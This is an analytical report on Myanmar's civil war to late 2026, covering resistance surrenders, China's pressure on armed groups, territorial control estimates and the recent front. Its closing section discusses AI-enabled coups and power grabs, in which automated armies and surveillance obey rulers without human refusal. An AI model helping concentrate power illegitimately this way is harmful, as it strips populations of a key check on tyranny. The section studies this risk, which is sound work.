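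Some surrenders are harder to dismiss because people on the resistance side confirmed them. A PDF member told DVB that more than 30 fighters from outside the NUG's command had surrendered in Wetlet, Sagaing, and called them people of "questionable character". A source close to the PDF also confirmed that about 60 people, half of them PDF members, had handed over their weapons elsewhere in the region after "friction" with NUG battalions. DVB's *Surrenders and internal friction reported among resistance ranks in Sagaing Region* (2026) notes that neither the regime nor the NUG's defence ministry had confirmed this.

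The same article mentions reports that the commander of an NUG battalion, Wai Zin Aung, had surrendered on 30 September after stealing money and a gun from his unit. The PDF warned people in Chaung-U to expect air strikes in case he had passed on intelligence. Even one well-informed defector could therefore do disproportionate damage. The army has also rearmed some former fighters as militiamen.

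The regime exaggerates these surrenders, and the NUG has the same motive to exaggerate desertions from the army. But several of the surrenders that the resistance side has confirmed involve quarrels with other resistance forces. The army can offer protection as well as money to a small group that is losing such a quarrel.

### What division cost in 2024

ACLED warned in November 2024 that the resistance was unlikely to win the further victories it needed unless its groups coordinated more closely. The army was then at its weakest, but the PDFs near Mandalay never got the help they needed from the TNLA and MNDAA. After those two groups stopped fighting, the army moved battalions from the ceasefire areas to attack groups that were still fighting.

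This is good evidence that division helped the army recover, but weaker evidence that better command would have won the war. The MNDAA and TNLA had never agreed to serve under the NUG, and a stronger NUG headquarters would not have changed their aims or relieved Chinese pressure on them. The PDFs also lacked artillery and anti-aircraft weapons. Even if all 300 battalions had fully obeyed the NUG, it might not have been able to take Mandalay without the northern armies.

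Division also has a military advantage. USIP described the early resistance as a network of guerrilla cells, and such a network has no headquarters whose capture would end the fighting and no leader who can surrender for everyone. At Laukkai in 2024, six of the army's brigadier generals surrendered with some 2,400 soldiers under one agreement. When Bo Nagar, one of the most famous resistance commanders in Sagaing, went over to the army, he seems to have brought only his family and a handful of men.

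Sagaing had more political violence than any other state or region in both the second half of 2025 and the first seven months of 2026, so the army had not pacified it after five years. But Michaels judges that PDFs without central command cannot match the territorial gains of the ethnic armies. ACLED found that when small groups attack and disappear, the army punishes the nearest village.

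## China's part in the regime's survival

China helped the Brotherhood Alliance defeat the army in northern Shan State, then helped the army recover. It let the alliance attack in October 2023. From August 2024 it restricted the alliance's trade, electricity and ammunition until two of its three members had left the war. The regime would probably have survived 2024 without this help, but it would have regained much less ground in 2025.

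### From tolerance to alarm

In 2023 Beijing's main quarrel with the generals was over online fraud. The scam compounds in Kokang operated in territory controlled by an army-allied border guard force under Bai Saocheng. According to ISP-Myanmar's *Managing the Margins* (2026), neither Bai nor the regime acted when China asked them to close the compounds. Reports emerged in October that 60 Chinese nationals, including undercover police officers, had been murdered in Bai's territory. The alliance attacked that month, promising to end the scams, and China did not object, which Crisis Group calls tacit support.

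China also put pressure on the army during the offensive. In the second week of December, while the two sides were in talks, China issued arrest warrants for the border guard leaders the army relied on to defend Kokang. The army ignored a 31 December deadline to leave, the alliance resumed its attack, and the garrison at Laukkai surrendered within days. USIP attributes the surrender partly to Chinese pressure.

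The two sides then agreed to a ceasefire in China, known as the Haigeng agreement, which was announced on 12 January 2024. Within a day, witnesses heard widespread gunfire in northern Shan State, according to Voice of America's *Myanmar Conflict Unveils Complex Dynamics of China's Interests*. After that, the ceasefire mostly held there until June. A related deal reportedly gave the regime 30 percent of the border taxes at Chinshwehaw and the MNDAA the rest, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Lashio Handover*. Beijing wanted a fuller settlement so that trade could resume. But USIP's *Myanmar’s Resistance Manages to Defy Chinese Pressure* reports that both sides used the ceasefire to prepare for more fighting, and talks collapsed in mid-May.

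China opposed the second phase of the offensive (The Diplomat, 2024) and became alarmed when Lashio fell on 3 August. Rumours spread that the NUG would open an office in the city and make the MNDAA's leader vice-president after victory. The MNDAA called this disinformation. ISP-Myanmar thinks Beijing worried that the MNDAA was slipping out of its control by working with newer armed groups and the international media. Beijing also saw nobody who could replace the central government if it fell.

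Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Min Aung Hlaing in Naypyidaw on 14 August. On 27 August a Chinese diplomat met leaders of the United Wa State Army. According to a leaked record, the diplomat said the capture of Lashio had badly damaged relations between China and Myanmar, and blamed the Wa for failing to cut the MNDAA off completely.

### How the pressure works

Border areas depend on China for many goods and some of their electricity and internet service. After Lashio fell, China closed crossings, cut power and internet service to the MNDAA and TNLA, and told the Wa to do the same. People in Myanmar call this the "five cuts". Lists of the five vary, but they usually include electricity, internet access and basic supplies. The cuts deprive an armed group of taxes on trade and make life harder for civilians, who may then press the group to settle. In a survey of more than 1,000 people, ISP-Myanmar's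 *The State of Myanmar* (2026) found that 85 percent reported shortages of imported goods because of blocked trade routes.

China can also reopen a border crossing as a reward. *Too Little, Too Late* (Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung, 2025) reports that after the MNDAA signed a ceasefire in January 2025, China reopened three main border gates but kept three others shut.

Beijing apparently also put pressure on the MNDAA's leader personally. Peng Daxun, also known as Peng Deren, travelled to Yunnan province in the autumn of 2024 and did not return. A source close to the MNDAA said China had put him under house arrest to make the group leave Lashio (Radio Free Asia, *Leader of rebel army detained in China’s Yunnan province*, 2024). China's foreign ministry denied this and said he was having medical treatment (Radio Free Asia, *Chinese Foreign Ministry says rebel army’s leader is not under house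 arrest*, 2024). Detention would have kept him from directing the war and reminded his colleagues that China could replace him. According to the leaked record of the August meeting, Chinese officials had already asked how much longer he might lead the MNDAA.

To cut off ammunition, China had to put pressure on the Wa, whose factories make rifles that PDFs as far away as Sagaing use. China froze Wa assets, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *International News Overview* (2025), and had restricted imports into Wa territory since about August 2024. Shan Herald Agency for News' *UWSA OPTING OUT OF SUPPORTER ROLE* reports that on 20 August 2025 the Wa told the MNDAA, the TNLA and a Shan army that they would no longer give any organization weapons, economic aid or passage for military purposes. The Wa vice-chair, Zhao Guoan, said the Wa faced their worst survival crisis in 40 years. Eleven Media's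 *China eases Wa border restrictions after UWSA halts arms support* reports that China then let all goods except military equipment cross the border again.

The shortage badly affected PDFs in the Dry Zone. Frontier Myanmar's *'Hard to fight'* reports that the price of an automatic rifle there rose from about 10 million kyat ($2,490) to 25 million after the Wa announcement. A rifle bullet rose from 5,000 to 8,500 kyat during 2025, partly because the currency was falling. A member of one battalion said a major battle takes at least 30,000 bullets, which would cost 255 million kyat at the new price. Some PDFs get about 10 million kyat a quarter from the NUG, enough for fewer than 1,200 bullets.

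The shortages began before the Wa announcement, as the northern armies gave in to China. In April 2025 nearly 1,000 fighters from nine PDFs attacked a base in Myaung township, Sagaing, and had to withdraw when their ammunition ran low.

China had less success with the KIA and the Arakan Army. After the KIA captured the rare-earth mines at Pangwa in 2024, China closed the crossings into Kachin State, and fuel prices there rose by 200 percent. But Chinese industry wanted the minerals, and the border reopened and exports resumed after a meeting in Kunming that December. Rakhine State has no border with China, and the Arakan Army controls land around several Chinese projects there. Both groups were still fighting the regime in late 2026.

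### How the MNDAA and TNLA left the war

The MNDAA signed its ceasefire in Kunming in January 2025. China's foreign ministry did not mention Lashio when it announced the deal, according to Myanmar Now's *Kokang army to withdraw from Lashio under Chinese-brokered ceasefire with Myanmar junta*. But in April MNDAA fighters escorted the regime's troops back into the city while Deng Xijun, China's special envoy for Asian affairs, led a team monitoring the handover. In return, Michaels writes, the MNDAA got de facto recognition of a border area much larger than the one it had set out to recover. The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar (2025) called the handover a betrayal of the hundreds of people who died taking Lashio.

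The TNLA held out for another nine months. It kept working with PDFs, and two rounds of talks with the military, in February and April 2025, produced no agreement. The MNDAA had stopped selling it ammunition, and the TNLA eventually ran out, according to CNI's *TNLA says Chinese influence is for its self-interests* (2025).

ACLED found that the return of Lashio also opened the road to Mandalay for the army's operations. The army took Nawnghkio from the TNLA in July, and Kyaukme and Hsipaw by October. The TNLA signed a ceasefire on 29 October and handed over Mogok and Momeik (also called Mongmit) a month later. One of its leaders, Tar Bone Kyaw, said in December that the group had run critically short of ammunition, money and fighters, and owed huge sums for weapons.

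The ceasefire did not protect the TNLA from the MNDAA, which attacked it at Kutkai in March 2026. The TNLA had asked Beijing to mediate before the attack, without result. China kept silent during the offensive and reportedly discouraged a Wa-led coalition of armed groups from intervening, according to ACLED's *The recent territorial clashes within Myanmar’s Brotherhood Alliance signal a shift* (2026).

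Besides freeing troops for other fronts, these deals gave the army a base in Momeik. A column advancing from there has been fighting the KIA near Mabein since early October 2026, according to DVB's *Military sends convoy to Mogok as clashes persist one year after handover* (2026). The army gained less at Mogok, because PDFs moved into areas the TNLA was leaving. A resident told DVB that the regime controls only the urban areas. *JUNTA'S 'MAJOR' OFFENSIVE FALTERS* (Sai Wansai, 2026) describes the September offensive in Rakhine as the regime's most aggressive attempt in years to retake territory there. The army would have had more difficulty finding troops for that offensive if the Arakan Army's two allies had still been fighting in Shan State.

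### Arms, money and recognition

Wang Yi pledged $3 billion to the regime in 2024, including money for a census and elections. China also supplied drones and aircraft, and helped Myanmar's arms factories through the state-owned company China South Industries. In February 2025 the regime passed a law letting Chinese security firms operate in Myanmar. Their guards could free soldiers for the front, but the military had been reluctant to let the firms in because guarding Chinese projects itself gave it influence over Beijing.

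Chinese leaders mostly kept Min Aung Hlaing at a distance after the coup until November 2024, when they invited him to Kunming, though not to Beijing. Xi Jinping met him twice in 2025. Tan (2025) reported in *China says it doesn't interfere. The war next door suggests otherwise* that Deng offered "all the necessary material and assistance" for the elections in October 2025. ACLED thought Beijing probably hoped that the vote would spread power beyond Min Aung Hlaing and produce a civilian-fronted government that other countries would recognize.

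China kept supporting Min Aung Hlaing after he became president. Wang met him in Naypyidaw on 25 April 2026 (CNI, *China holds leverage over both the Myanmar government and armed groups*, 2026). On 16 June Xi received him in Beijing on a state visit and promised to support the new government and Myanmar's territorial integrity (Xinhua, *Chinese president holds talks with Myanmar counterpart*, 2026). But China had not given him everything he wanted. *China's Xi vows support for Myanmar* (Zhou, 2026) reported that he was expected to ask China to reopen trade routes it had restricted for fear that the fighting would cross the border.

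### What China wants

Many analysts think China is trying to secure a corridor to the Indian Ocean and a supply of minerals. Oil and gas pipelines from Kyaukphyu, on the Rakhine coast, to Yunnan already let some of China's fuel avoid the Strait of Malacca. Myanmar supplied 57 percent of China's rare-earth imports in 2024, according to Arnold. Janes, a defence intelligence firm, counted $5.6 billion in Chinese investments announced in Myanmar that year. *L'idea di pace secondo Pechino* (Mandri, 2026), reported from Shan State, describes China as reshaping the war to protect a crucial stretch of its new Silk Road. USIP likewise saw a Chinese plan to divide the resistance and consolidate military rule through separate deals.

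Michaels doubts that China has a grand plan. A working economic corridor would need peace across Myanmar, but China's ceasefires calm the border and free the army to fight elsewhere. He thinks Beijing expects the war to continue indefinitely and mainly reacts to events. He believes it wants neither side to win and wants friendly armed groups to serve as a buffer along the border. Staunton (2026), in *China endorses Myanmar president and keeps door open to economic corridor*, also thinks Beijing's main interest is keeping instability out of China.

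Michaels's account better explains why China changed sides. If the corridor had been China's first priority, it would probably not have tolerated an offensive that cut the main trade road in 2023. China has also done business with the KIA over rare earths and held talks with the Arakan Army, so it does not need the regime to control every mine and port. ISP-Myanmar argues that China judges each group by how close it is to Chinese assets, how useful it is for pressuring Naypyidaw and how easily it could escape Chinese influence.

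Economic interests still help determine where China intervenes, and its deals with the MNDAA and TNLA centred on the trade road. Chinese diplomats have also urged Thailand to arrange something like the Lashio deal in south-eastern Myanmar, far from China's border, which is hard to explain if Beijing cares only about a quiet border. A better test of Michaels's account would come if the army grew strong enough to threaten the MNDAA or the Wa. If the account is right, China would then restrain the army.

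### Would the regime have fallen?

If China had stayed out from the start, the army might never have been in such danger, since the alliance attacked with China's consent and used Chinese-made drones. It is harder to say what would have happened if China had stayed neutral after Lashio fell.

Several analysts think China's intervention saved the regime. Ye Myo Hein told the Washington Post that the regime "might otherwise have collapsed", and Arnold calls China's actions decisive. Crisis Group's *Fractured Heartland* (2025) also describes the offensive as threatening the regime's survival when Beijing stepped in. At the time, weapons were plentiful in the Dry Zone and PDFs were approaching Mandalay. With northern troops and a steady supply of ammunition, the resistance might have besieged the city. The loss of Mandalay could have persuaded the regime's commanders that the leadership was finished.

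The timing is the best argument that the regime would not have collapsed in late 2024 without China's help. The MNDAA signed its ceasefire only in January 2025, the Wa ended their arms supplies that August, and the TNLA stopped fighting that October. In the last months of 2024 the army was still losing important places, including its western command at Ann, but no major unit mutinied and the government did not fall.

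China's early pressure may still have been crucial if it stopped the MNDAA from marching on Mandalay. But the MNDAA had already taken more than it originally wanted and had lost many fighters, so it might have stopped anyway. The regime was also training its first conscripts, and it had another major arms supplier in Russia, which sold it about $406 million in weapons from the coup to May 2023, compared with China's $267 million.

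China probably made more difference to the army's recovery in 2025. ISP-Myanmar calls it "misleading" to credit Beijing alone, and points to conscription, better use of air power and more authority for local commanders. Its *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026) reports that the army had regained 22 towns by June 2026, 19 of them by force and only Lashio, Mogok and Momeik through Chinese mediation. That count understates China's effect, because the army took some of the 19 from the TNLA, which was short of ammunition partly because of China. The Irrawaddy's *China's Support of Myanmar Junta Will Prove Short-Sighted* argues that the counter-offensives would have stalled without Chinese money, however many conscripts the army had.

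In March 2025 Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung thought Chinese military aid might not reverse the army's losses, but within months the army was retaking towns. They may have underestimated the aid, the conscripts or the effect of the ceasefires. Without Chinese pressure, the army would have had to use its new conscripts against the MNDAA and a well-supplied TNLA as well as its other opponents. It might still have held the central cities through 2025, but it would probably not have regained Lashio, and a later collapse would have been much more likely.

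## Who holds which territory in late 2026

By the end of June 2026 the regime had regained about a fifth of the towns it had lost since the coup, but less than a tenth of the land. It holds the big cities and has reopened several main roads. Ethnic armies govern most of the borderlands, and in much of central Myanmar nobody is fully in charge.

### Why the published shares differ

The best-known counts of who holds territory in Myanmar define control differently. An army can keep a garrison in a town where it runs no schools or courts, while its enemies tax the trucks on the road outside. Whether the army controls that town depends on the definition.

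For a BBC study of late 2024, researchers questioned several sources about each of more than 14,000 village groups. They counted an area as held by the military only if troops were present and local administration or services worked normally. They counted it as held by the resistance or an ethnic army if the military was largely absent and had not operated on the ground for more than three months. All other areas were classed as contested, including places where opposition fighters could come and go. By these criteria, the military held 21 percent of the territory, its opponents held 42 percent, and the remaining 37 percent was contested. The study left out areas officially designated as forest.

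Other counts use townships, which are much larger. In May 2024 the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar found that the generals had lost "complete authority" over townships with 86 percent of the territory and 67 percent of the population, according to *Myanmar military control weakening as anti-coup forces advance*. This count would include townships where the army had lost only some of its authority, so it doesn't show that the resistance held 86 percent of the country. That leaves 14 percent of the land and 33 percent of the people in townships still fully under the generals, so the regime looks stronger by population than by land.

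According to BTI, a German foundation's index of political change, the NUG claimed full control of 95 of the 330 townships in January 2025 and attributed just over 107 to the regime, but these claims were hard to verify. A year later the regime held its election in 236 townships, but a vote in the main town is weak evidence of who runs the villages around it.

| Measure | Source | Date | Regime | Its opponents | Neither, or unclear |
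|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | BBC | November 2024 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Townships | NUG claim, in BTI | January 2025 | more than 107 | 95 | fewer than 128 |
| Townships with voting | Regime's election | January 2026 | 236 | – | 94 without voting |
| Land | ISP-Myanmar | May 2026 | 61%, by subtraction | 39% | no separate figure |

The last row comes from ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces' Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026). It puts land outside the military's control at 39.3 percent, slightly more than the 38 percent for the end of 2025, although the regime had retaken six more towns in the meantime. The resistance may have gained countryside, but the method may also have changed. The later map is supposed to show only areas linked to Operation 1027, while the earlier one included Wa territory. ISP-Myanmar's July figures imply about 37 percent, and differences this small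 do not establish a trend.

### Towns regained and roads reopened

Towns are easier to count than land, but the totals still differ. ISP-Myanmar counts 101 towns that the army has lost since the coup and 22 that it had regained by the end of June 2026, which leaves 79 outside its control. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta's Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026) counts 104 lost and 17 regained by the middle of May. ACLED estimates that the army had regained about 27 by July. The different dates explain part of the gap, and the groups probably also differ on what counts as a town and when it has changed hands.

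Captures can be hard to date, and sources disagree about when the army retook Khampat, a town on the road between Kale and the Indian border. ISP-Myanmar gives the date as 20 June. Burma News International's *Fighting continues in Khampat despite junta claims of retaking town* reported that troops had occupied three wards but were still fighting for a fourth, around the police station and the immigration office. A later article, *Displaced Civilians Fear Returning to Strategic Myanmar Border Town Retaken by Junta*, dates the area's recapture to late July and says most displaced residents were too frightened to go home.

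The army regained about 24,100 square kilometres along with the 22 towns. ISP-Myanmar calculates that this is 8.86 percent of the territory the military had lost, and it is less than 4 percent of the country. These figures understate the army's gains because many of the towns are on main roads. An army that holds a road can move troops and ammunition by truck instead of by air or river, and can tax the trade along it. Its opponents lose a supply line and may be split into pockets that cannot reinforce each other.

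In October 2025, ethnic armies still held nearly half of the road from Mandalay to Muse, on the Chinese border, according to ISP-Myanmar. By July 2026 the army had reopened the stretch from Mandalay to Lashio, as well as the road inland from Myawaddy, on the Thai border. Beyond Lashio, the road to Muse passes through Kutkai, which the MNDAA took from the TNLA in March. The regime has regained only 11.3 percent of the land it lost in northern Shan State, mostly towns important to trade with China, according to Burma News International's *Junta retakes 11.3 percent of lost northern Shan State territories*. Ethnic armies still hold most of the countryside around those towns.

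Falam is also valuable because it has the only airport in Chin State and controls a trade road to India. DVB reported in Burmese in September 2026 that the army had used about 1,000 ground troops and hundreds of air strikes to retake the town that April. Salai William Chin, of the Chin Brotherhood, said the loss had taught his side that taking a town and holding it were completely different challenges.

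The army has the same problem. It has set up more than 30 outposts to secure two highways from Kalay into Chin State, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Struggles to Establish Control in Chin State Despite Retaking Several Towns*. The article relies on the Chinland Council, a rival government with an interest in understating the army's control. But outposts along a road tie up troops, and in late 2023 the army had to abandon dozens of small posts in northern Shan State.

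### Regime cities and ethnic homelands

The regime holds Yangon, Mandalay, Naypyidaw and the state capitals, and the main roads through the central plains. Most of its officials, courts and tax offices are in these places. Its administration is still incomplete in the towns it has retaken.

The most complete alternative to the regime's government is in Rakhine State. The Arakan Army holds 14 of the state's 17 townships. The Myanmar army holds only Sittwe, the island of Manaung, and Kyaukphyu, where the oil and gas pipelines to China begin. The Arakan Army governs through its political wing, the United League of Arakan. The League started running its own courts during a ceasefire that began in late 2020, when the Myanmar army still held every town.

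The league collects taxes and provides public services, according to RSIS. According to other reports, the Arakan Army has entered Bangladeshi waters to demand taxes on goods, and it seized at least 235 Bangladeshi fishermen in the first nine months of 2025. RSIS, citing a Bangladeshi newspaper, adds that the group earns money from drug trafficking and charges other smugglers for safe passage. Like the regime, it conscripts people.

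The Arakan Army's government can tax and conscript people but has trouble feeding them. The military has blockaded Rakhine since late 2023, and hundreds of thousands of civilians there and in southern Chin State depend almost entirely on food, fuel and medicine brought overland from India, according to DVB. Not everyone accepts the Arakan Army's rule, either. In 2025 four Rohingya armed groups stopped fighting each other and joined the military against the Arakan Army.

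Two rival resistance administrations and the regime each govern parts of Chin State. The Chinland Council adopted a constitution in December 2023 that provides for a legislature, a government and courts. It says it administers most of the state's villages, and that orders from Naypyidaw never reached many of them even before the war. The Chin Brotherhood, which belongs to a separate political council, holds the southern towns of Mindat, Kanpetlet and Matupi. The regime holds Hakha, Tedim and most of the towns it retook in the north.

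Sumlut and Zulueta-Fülscher found that, of the ethnic states, only Chin and Karenni had started applying new interim constitutions or similar arrangements. The Kachin and Karen organizations rely on older systems, including schools and courts they have run for decades. Karenni groups govern much of Kayah State, but in mid-2025 the army retook Moebye and Demoso, on the supply routes to southern Shan State.

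In Kokang and the neighbouring areas, the MNDAA's ceasefire protects its government from the army. ACLED reports that the MNDAA and TNLA have expanded mining to pay for Operation 1027. One such expansion led to an accidental explosion on 31 May 2026 that caused dozens of civilian casualties. Both groups now rule areas where their own people are a minority. They want these areas to become autonomous states, but other residents may not want this.

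### The contested centre

The resistance has found it much harder to govern Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay regions. All three have interim constitutions or arrangements, which draw partly on the parliaments elected in 2020. Sumlut and Zulueta-Fülscher report that the new bodies have been slow to put them into practice because the army keeps attacking and many residents have fled. Yangon also has interim arrangements, but they are largely symbolic because the resistance holds no territory there.

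ACLED ranked these three regions as the most violent in the country in both the second half of 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. The resistance can keep regime officials out of many villages there, but not a column of several hundred soldiers. Such places are better classed as "contested" than as held by either side.

### The front in November and December 2026

In early November the army advanced in the south. State media announced on the 10th that the army had captured 11 bases in the jungle between Mon State and Bago Region, about 120 kilometres north-east of Yangon. They included a Karen battalion headquarters and an NUG regional headquarters that the NUG had said commanded 12 PDF battalions. ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that nobody had challenged state media's account or been able to confirm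 it independently. State media mentioned only four armed clashes in the six-day operation, so the defenders probably left most of the bases without a fight.

Two days earlier, DVB's *KNU confirms loss of two regime outposts to military in Karen State* (2026) had reported another setback for the Karen forces. But on 6 December KIC News, a Karen outlet, reported in Burmese that those forces were besieging an army hilltop base at Wawlay, south of Myawaddy. The army had sent reinforcements and stepped up its bombing, and there had been heavy fighting at three places since 1 December.

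The KIA did better in northern Shan State. A KIA source told DVB that regime troops withdrew from the village of Kinchaung to the town of Momeik on 19 November, which cut the army's supply road from Mandalay. The KIA and its allies took three forward camps along that road, and the air force then bombed the area for days, according to a DVB report in Burmese from 24 November 2026. The army had regained Momeik a year earlier through a Chinese-brokered deal. Fighting also continued around Bhamo, almost two years after the KIA first attacked it.

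The army was advancing along the road between Magway Region and southern Chin State. On 7 November it recaptured the village of Shweaungtha, about 48 kilometres north of Mindat. Zin Yaw, the defector, told DVB that the army could now block trade from India into Chin and Rakhine states. Doing so could tighten the blockade of Rakhine without the army having to win a battle there. The army was also trying to regain sources of revenue, as DVB's *Hundreds of troops advance across Magway Region to recapture resistance-held oilfields* (2026) reported in late October.

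The army's gains inside Rakhine were small, including the one described in DVB's *Military recaptures Ngapyi Island village as fighting with Arakan Army continues* (2026). According to a Burmese-language DVB report, state newspapers said on 2 December that the army had retaken three villages in Ponnagyun township, near Sittwe. Two days later, DVB reported that an entire column had pulled back on the mountain road between Ann and Magway Region after its battalion commander was wounded.

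### Stalemate, recovery or partition

The army retook eight towns in the first half of 2026. The resistance's most recent capture, as of mid-May, was a small town in Bago Region on 9 January, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor. The autumn looks more like a stalemate. Both sides gained ground in November and early December, mostly by taking villages, outposts and bases.

If the regime were slowly recovering, it would steadily regain towns and then set up working administrations in them. It has done the first: by ISP-Myanmar's count, the army retook four towns in 2024, ten in 2025 and eight in early 2026. At the early 2026 rate, it would need about five more years to retake the other 79, provided it lost none. It may well slow down, because China helped it regain three of the 22, and 24 of the lost towns are in Rakhine, where its big offensive has made little headway. Min Zaw Oo, who runs a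 think tank in Myanmar, expected the military to keep trying to retake territory for another three years, according to The Star's *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025).

Crisis Group thought in 2024 that Myanmar was heading towards a breakup into self-governing statelets, with the regime holding on in the centre. If such a partition were to last, the share of land outside the regime's control would stay roughly constant and fighting along the boundaries would die down. Northern Shan State has moved in that direction since the ceasefires, falling from fourth to twelfth in ACLED's ranking of regions by violence. But Chin State, where the army attacked, rose from fourteenth to seventh. The Arakan Army is not treating its borders as settled either. It and its allies have extended their operations into Bago and Ayeyarwady regions, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Arakan Army and the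 Quest for Total Control of Arakan State*.

Partition and recovery can happen together. The regime could regain most of the main roads and central towns while the Arakan Army, the Wa and the MNDAA kept governing their own territories. Sumlut and Zulueta-Fülscher think the military is unlikely to control the whole country even in their most favourable scenario for it, so the centre is the better test of a recovery. In September 2025 the regime had 63 townships under martial law, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Significant Territories Under The Resistance's Hand* (2025). Lifting martial law in the central ones, reopening their schools and collecting taxes there without sending in troops would be stronger evidence of recovery than retaking another ten towns.

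## What carries over to automated armies and police

Myanmar's generals held their army together through fear, money and isolation, but still ran short of reliable men. Some researchers expect AI to free future rulers from this problem, because machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials without refusing orders. Myanmar's army is far from automated, but its soldiers rarely changed sides, so the war gives some idea of what can still limit a ruler when open refusal is rare.

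### The argument about loyal machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They are mainly concerned with how a small group could seize power. One of their routes is that leaders replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so that they no longer need anyone's support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea to a dictator already in power, who could build a force of drones and robots that follows every order and suppresses uprisings. The argument has four steps:

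1. Nobody can coerce a country alone, so a ruler needs many soldiers, police and officials to cooperate.
2. These people sometimes refuse, and rulers hold back from some actions for fear that they will.
3. AI systems will be able to do enough of these people's work.
4. The systems will obey whoever controls them, whatever the order.

If all four hold, human refusal no longer limits the ruler, though other limits may remain. An early version of this argument, Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), points out that autonomous weapons don't ask for raises or change their minds about a policy. It concedes that people might still rise up, and that the ruler's survival would then depend on things like natural resources, foreign aid and technology.

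Myanmar's generals feared that their own forces would refuse orders, but this fear mostly limited whom they recruited and how well they armed them. They left the conscription law unused for 13 years, apparently because they thought conscripts might turn on them, and gave some militias only old flintlocks. The fear did not stop them from ordering troops to shoot protesters or burn Bamar villages.

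Some weapons already need fewer people. Vision of Humanity's summary of the 2026 Global Peace Index reports that Russia has fielded drones that identify targets without an operator, and that one person controlled more than 200 drones in a demonstration. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that competition will push armies further toward automation, because a commander who turns down a faster, cheaper system may look irresponsible. It asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war.

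Whether the machines would always obey depends partly on how developers build them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A dictator would presumably look for a model without that instruction. But *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states won't be able to keep autonomous AI aligned with their values or punish it when it breaks the law, and that autonomous AI will make them less secure. Myanmar has no autonomous army on which to test either view.

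### The limits that soldiers imposed

Soldiers limited the generals in several ways without mutinying. The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen to each limit if machines did nearly all of the soldiers' work.

| Limit in Myanmar | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Too few recruits | Removed, if the ruler can get enough machines |
| Desertion | Removed |
| Surrender of garrisons | Weakened |
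| Leaks by insiders | Weakened |
| Weapons changing hands | Weakened, unless opponents can take control of the machines |

The shortage of recruits did the generals the most harm, leaving them with half-empty battalions and no reserves when the Brotherhood Alliance attacked. Automation would reduce the need for recruits. It would also let a ruler keep the army loyal with less damage to its effectiveness. Min Aung Hlaing's purges of experienced commanders protected him but weakened the army. A ruler with few human officers to fear could choose them for their competence.

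Garrisons surrendered when they were cut off, short of supplies and worried about their families. Machines have no families, but they need power, ammunition and repairs, so an isolated base defended by machines would also stop working eventually. But the attackers could not negotiate its surrender. At Laukkai, a negotiated surrender saved the MNDAA from having to storm the town. Against machines, it might have had to destroy them all or wait for them to run down.

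Leaks from an automated force would be rarer because fewer people would know its plans. The major who spied for the resistance was one of thousands of officers. An automated force would still have technicians, programmers and a few commanders. The ruler could watch them closely, but each of them might know far more than a major does.

Captured weapons helped the resistance keep advancing. Arnold describes how the Brotherhood Alliance used seized artillery and mortars in its next attacks. Anyone who has shells and knows how to fire a howitzer can use a captured one, but a manufacturer could build a drone that shuts down when an unauthorized user tries to operate it.

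Automation would not settle quarrels among the few people who control the machines. Myanmar now has a president and a commander-in-chief who can each promote their own followers. If either could command an automated force alone, he would need fewer allies to remove the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely.

### AI surveillance in Myanmar

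Surveillance is easier to automate than combat, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI sharply reduces the money and labour surveillance requires. In December 2020, shortly before the coup, the authorities switched on 335 Huawei cameras in Naypyidaw that could recognize faces and licence plates, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar facial recognition system threatens rights* (2021). Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism* reports that the regime expanded the network with equipment from three Chinese companies, and that police have arrested protesters after matching their faces to camera footage.

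The main tool now is the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS), which officials use to check travellers against a national database that marks wanted people. The immigration ministry began building the database in 2022 from paper records on what it said were 52 million citizens. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* says PSMS was deployed in March 2024. A year later, police began using tablets connected to the database at highway checkpoints, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025).

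Police in Mandalay Region used the new system to arrest 1,657 people between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day, including alleged deserters from the army and police. Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* cites an official order from August confirming that the authorities use the system against deserters, fugitives and activists. A member of the Civil Disobedience Movement told the outlet that an immigration officer at a border bridge had scanned his card, shown him the words "Black List" on the screen and refused to let him leave the country.

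It is unclear how much of this relied on AI. According to Human Rights Myanmar, the military claimed that the 1,657 were "fugitives" whose images matched the database, and a security specialist told Fulcrum that automated matches of names, numbers and faces seemed to have helped. But Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were checking people's details by hand. A digital list of wanted people could have produced most of these arrests without AI. Fulcrum also reports that the system is not fully integrated and the authorities still rely heavily on informants and watchlists compiled by people.

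The people running the checks also weaken them. The regime automated the database but not the police, so it still has its old problem of corrupt officials. A teacher on strike paid a broker about $16 to find out whether the database listed him, and travelled without worry after learning that it did not. On one bus, a policeman checked only young people from areas where the resistance was strong, because checking everyone would have taken too long. In Mon State, tighter use of the system led to more extortion as well as more arrests, according to Mon News' *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* (2025).

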